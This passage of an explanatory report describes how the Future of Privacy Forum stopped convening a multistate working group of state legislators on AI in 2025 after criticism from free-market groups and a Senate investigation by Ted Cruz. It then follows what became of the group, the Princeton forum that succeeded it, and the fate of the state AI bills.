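FPF stopped convening the working group on 25 February 2025, four weeks after the public forum. By then, consumer advocates had criticized the model bill as too weak, while free-market groups had said it would slow innovation. The free-market groups turned their attention to FPF.

The change of president made FPF an easier target. On 20 January Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI and, in a separate order, told federal agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts. FPF held federal grants and had publicly linked two of them to the Biden order.

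### From a social media challenge to the withdrawal

On 24 January Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's role in promoting the state bills. Polonetsky defended the group's work and called FPF a "neutral facilitator", according to R Street's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, an extract from a press report. According to the report, Workday had also endorsed the group's efforts, but R Street and the Mercatus Center, a research centre with similar views, focused on FPF.

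Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir, took the criticism further in a February opinion piece for Fox News (2025). He wrote that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to FPF over three fiscal years, and that non-profits like it were "busy drafting state bills" to preserve Biden's agenda. He pointed to "near-identical" bills in Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado, whose sponsors he described as "connected to FPF".

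All four states had a lawmaker on the working group's steering committee, so there was a connection, but Lonsdale gave no evidence that FPF had drafted any of the bills. He also argued that large technology companies would benefit most, because they could afford compliance work that would hold back smaller competitors.

Polonetsky announced the withdrawal in a statement from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). He said that critics had made inaccurate claims "in recent weeks" and that FPF did not want misperceptions about the working group to spread to its own larger mission. He conceded no fault and still thought the group had helped lawmakers find common ground and avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws. He did not name a replacement for FPF.

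### Cruz opens an investigation

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on 7 April. FPF had withdrawn almost six weeks earlier, so Cruz's investigation cannot explain its decision. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), Cruz wondered whether FPF had left because of Trump's order and how far federal grants had influenced its work in the states.

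He gave FPF until 21 April to supply written answers and documents. He asked for the names of everyone at FPF who had worked on the grants or with the working group, and a list of every web page FPF had updated since 5 November 2024, the day of the presidential election. He also requested the date, subject and participants of every working group meeting since January 2024. A full answer would have revealed much of the membership that FPF had kept private.

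FPF does not seem to have published a reply to Cruz. Its February statement remains its main public answer to the accusations, although Polonetsky wrote it before he saw the letter.

### Did federal grants pay for the group?

In the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz stated as fact that FPF had used grant money to push states towards "left-wing AI laws". In his letter, he only asked whether the grants had influenced that work.

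FPF had already denied this in its February statement. Polonetsky said that more than 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector, and that it had neither sought nor received grants for the working group or any other work on state legislation. He said the government money supported training on cross-border data flows and efforts to advance privacy-enhancing technologies, which can let researchers use sensitive data that would otherwise be unavailable.

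The records that Cruz cited partly support this account. The National Science Foundation (NSF) award was for a research network on "Privacy Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics". FPF received that grant and another from the Department of Energy in February 2024, five months after the working group first met, so they cannot have paid for the group's launch.

However, FPF had itself tied the grants to Biden's policy. In its original press release, it said they would "advance" the White House executive order and praised the administration for prioritising equity in AI. FPF later changed the headline to refer to privacy-enhancing technologies and removed the references to equity. Cruz cited a copy archived on 8 December 2024 that still had the old headline, and Lonsdale complained about the change in February, so FPF probably made it in the weeks around Trump's inauguration.

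Cruz called this an attempt to hide FPF's past support for the order. In his February statement, Polonetsky promised that FPF would remain "fully transparent" but did not explain the edit. FPF may have been trying to protect its grants or its standing with the new administration. Either motive would be a fair reason to criticise FPF, but neither would show that the grants paid for work on state bills.

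Staff records could help settle the question. Cruz would have had a much stronger case if the same employees had charged time to the grants while working with the legislators. He asked for names that might have shown such an overlap, but no such records seem to be public.

### Did FPF shape the bills?

Cruz's press release called FPF "a key player in the creation" of Giovanni Capriglione's bill, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. Cruz's letter mentioned the bill only in a footnote, which listed it with Virginia's and Colorado's among state AI laws "developed with FPF's assistance". The footnote cited no source for this, and only Colorado's was law at the time.

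Critics had made similar claims before Cruz did, and Polonetsky had answered them in his February statement. He denied that FPF had played "any role" in the Texas bill and said the group had taken no position on it. He said Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group once led by Brooke Rollins, Trump's agriculture secretary. Capriglione had also said he held local hearings to gather comments.

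No public document shows that FPF wrote any part of the Texas bill, but the denial of "any role" was too broad. FPF gave people a place to discuss the bill, which is a role, though a much smaller one than creating it. Capriglione helped lead the group that FPF convened, and FPF had published the programme for the January forum, where witnesses suggested changes to his draft.

Cruz also wrote that steering committee members had introduced bills in states like Connecticut to address "FPF priorities like disparate impact and discrimination". He cited comments that FPF had submitted on Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 in February 2024. The comments show that FPF took part in the public debate over the bill, but not that Maroney got his priorities from FPF. Connecticut had put rules on discrimination and disparate impact into its 2023 law on government AI months before the working group first met.

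Maroney backed FPF's account, telling Privacy Daily that FPF was "purely providing administrative support". That understates its role, because it also helped find and screen speakers. But the steering committee had the final say, and Maroney had been planning both the group and a model bill since 2023. The evidence fits much better with FPF having some influence over what legislators heard than with it telling them what to write.

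The dispute over "European-style" rules was partly about the content of the bills. Cruz's press release compared the original Texas bill to European Union regulation and said the bill would have required testing and approval before anyone could use an AI system. Thierer warned Congress more broadly, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, that many states were importing "European-style technocratic regulatory policies".

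Polonetsky had said in February that FPF did not work to bring European-style regulation to US states, and had agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work there. The bills shared some features with the EU's AI Act, such as special duties for "high-risk" systems. Critics could reasonably object to that approach, but the resemblance is not evidence that FPF introduced it.

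### The pause

Later in April, Maroney said the working group was "on pause" because FPF had withdrawn. He told Privacy Daily it was "a shame" that a bipartisan process for bringing in experts could come under attack. He expected the group to continue with a new organisation convening it.

In May, some members were still working together, preparing an open letter against a US House proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Katie Fry Hester of Maryland was contacting Republicans who had signed the group's letter in December. Michelle Maldonado of Virginia said the proposal considered only the interests of business.

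It is unclear whether the members published that letter under the group's name. The House passed the moratorium in late May, but it failed after a debate in the Senate (Chilson, Frazier and colleagues, 2025, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*).

There is no public sign that the working group had resumed under its own name by late 2026. In April 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) page for the group still carried the notice that FPF no longer coordinated it. On the podcast, recorded in December 2025, Maroney reviewed a year of state AI legislation at length without mentioning the group.

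The group's pause most likely became permanent. Reporters wrote about the group within weeks of its first meeting in 2023, and the return of a forum with 200 members would probably have attracted some attention too. However, nobody seems to have announced that the group disbanded, and it could have kept meeting privately.

Connecticut's AI Working Group, which started work in 2026, was a group within that state's legislature, not a revival of the multistate group. Its co-chairs were Maroney and Representative Roland Lemar (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Connecticut’s AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting*, 2026).

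FPF kept working on state AI policy. In October 2025 it published *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a review of that year's bills. In June 2026 Justine Gluck, by then FPF's policy director, discussed the number of state bills with Fortune (2026). Maroney kept a connection to FPF, and by the end of 2025 he was serving on the leadership council of its Center for Artificial Intelligence.

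### Princeton's State AI Policy Forum

Seven months after FPF withdrew, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy offered state legislators another place to meet. Kshirsagar (2025) announced in *The State AI Policy Forum* that the forum would first meet on 26 September 2025. Legislators and their staff would attend by invitation only, under the Chatham House Rule, and a steering committee of legislators would guide the choice of topics.

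Kshirsagar thought legislators were caught between industry lobbyists who warned against regulation and advocacy groups that raised alarms. He wanted to give legislators evidence about what AI systems do and which policies might work. Princeton was also setting up an advisory council of academics from around the country. Kshirsagar described the forum's focus as "knowledge building rather than outcomes", so it was not meant to produce a common bill.

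The format was similar to the working group's, except that Princeton chose whom to invite. The host was also a university centre rather than a think tank with hundreds of corporate supporters, so it may have been less vulnerable to complaints about industry influence.

Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called the forum "a new multi-state legislative group" that would give legislators "a fresh start". That phrase suggests that some of them had been through the earlier effort, and Princeton could be the new convener that Maroney was hoping for in April, but there is no direct evidence of either. Princeton does not seem to have published a list of the forum's members or steering committee, so the overlap with the working group is unknown. There is also no public record of whether the forum met in 2026 or what it did that year.

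Other legislators coordinated less formally. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, started a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" in 2025, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). By March 2026 it had nine members from seven states and no Republicans. None were from Connecticut, so Maroney was not in it.

The chat's members shared bill language and compared what lobbyists were telling them. Bores said the chat was part of the reason he and his co-sponsor had removed a section on outside audits from a New York bill. The two thought the section had been weakened, and other members feared it would become the most any state could get. The chat therefore served some of the working group's former purposes, but only for a handful of people in one party.

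### What became of the 2025 bills

State legislators introduced 18 similar bills on bias and transparency in automated decisions in 2025, and no governor had signed one by October. These figures come from *Safeguards to Ensure that Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers*, a presentation to New Mexico legislators by Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Matt Scherer, who had criticised Workday's draft. Gedye and Scherer attributed the similarity largely to legislators "working together across state lines and copying one another". They did not name the working group, but their explanation fits what its members had said they were doing.

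Virginia's bill, which resembled Colorado's law, passed the legislature, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March, as the National Law Review's *The BR Privacy & Security Download* (2025) reported.

In Texas, Capriglione introduced a much reduced version of his bill on 14 March. Maroney said on the podcast that the law that eventually passed prohibits certain uses of AI and creates a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under looser rules. Gedye and Scherer presumably left the Texas bill out of their count because it no longer resembled the others.

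Maroney's own bill failed for a second time in Connecticut. He said that New Mexico's, sponsored by Christine Chandler, had come close to passing.

These failures came soon after FPF's withdrawal, but there is no evidence that the withdrawal caused them. Connecticut's bill had already died in 2024, when FPF was still convening the group, and Governor Lamont was still opposed in April 2025. Youngkin could have vetoed Virginia's bill regardless of who convened the group. The campaign against FPF and the resistance to the bills both came from the movement against state AI regulation, which more simply explains why they succeeded at about the same time.

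Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's law, the main success of the earlier round. The US Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement that same day, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado's legislators then replaced the law with the narrower one.

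Maroney had already decided to narrow his own bill. For 2026 he limited its rules on automated decisions to employment, telling Pluribus News that those protections were "the ones that we can get now". Connecticut passed an AI law that year. In the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026), Maroney and the two top Democrats in the state Senate called the Connecticut law "solid" in July and said they would look to other states for ideas about what to add in 2027.
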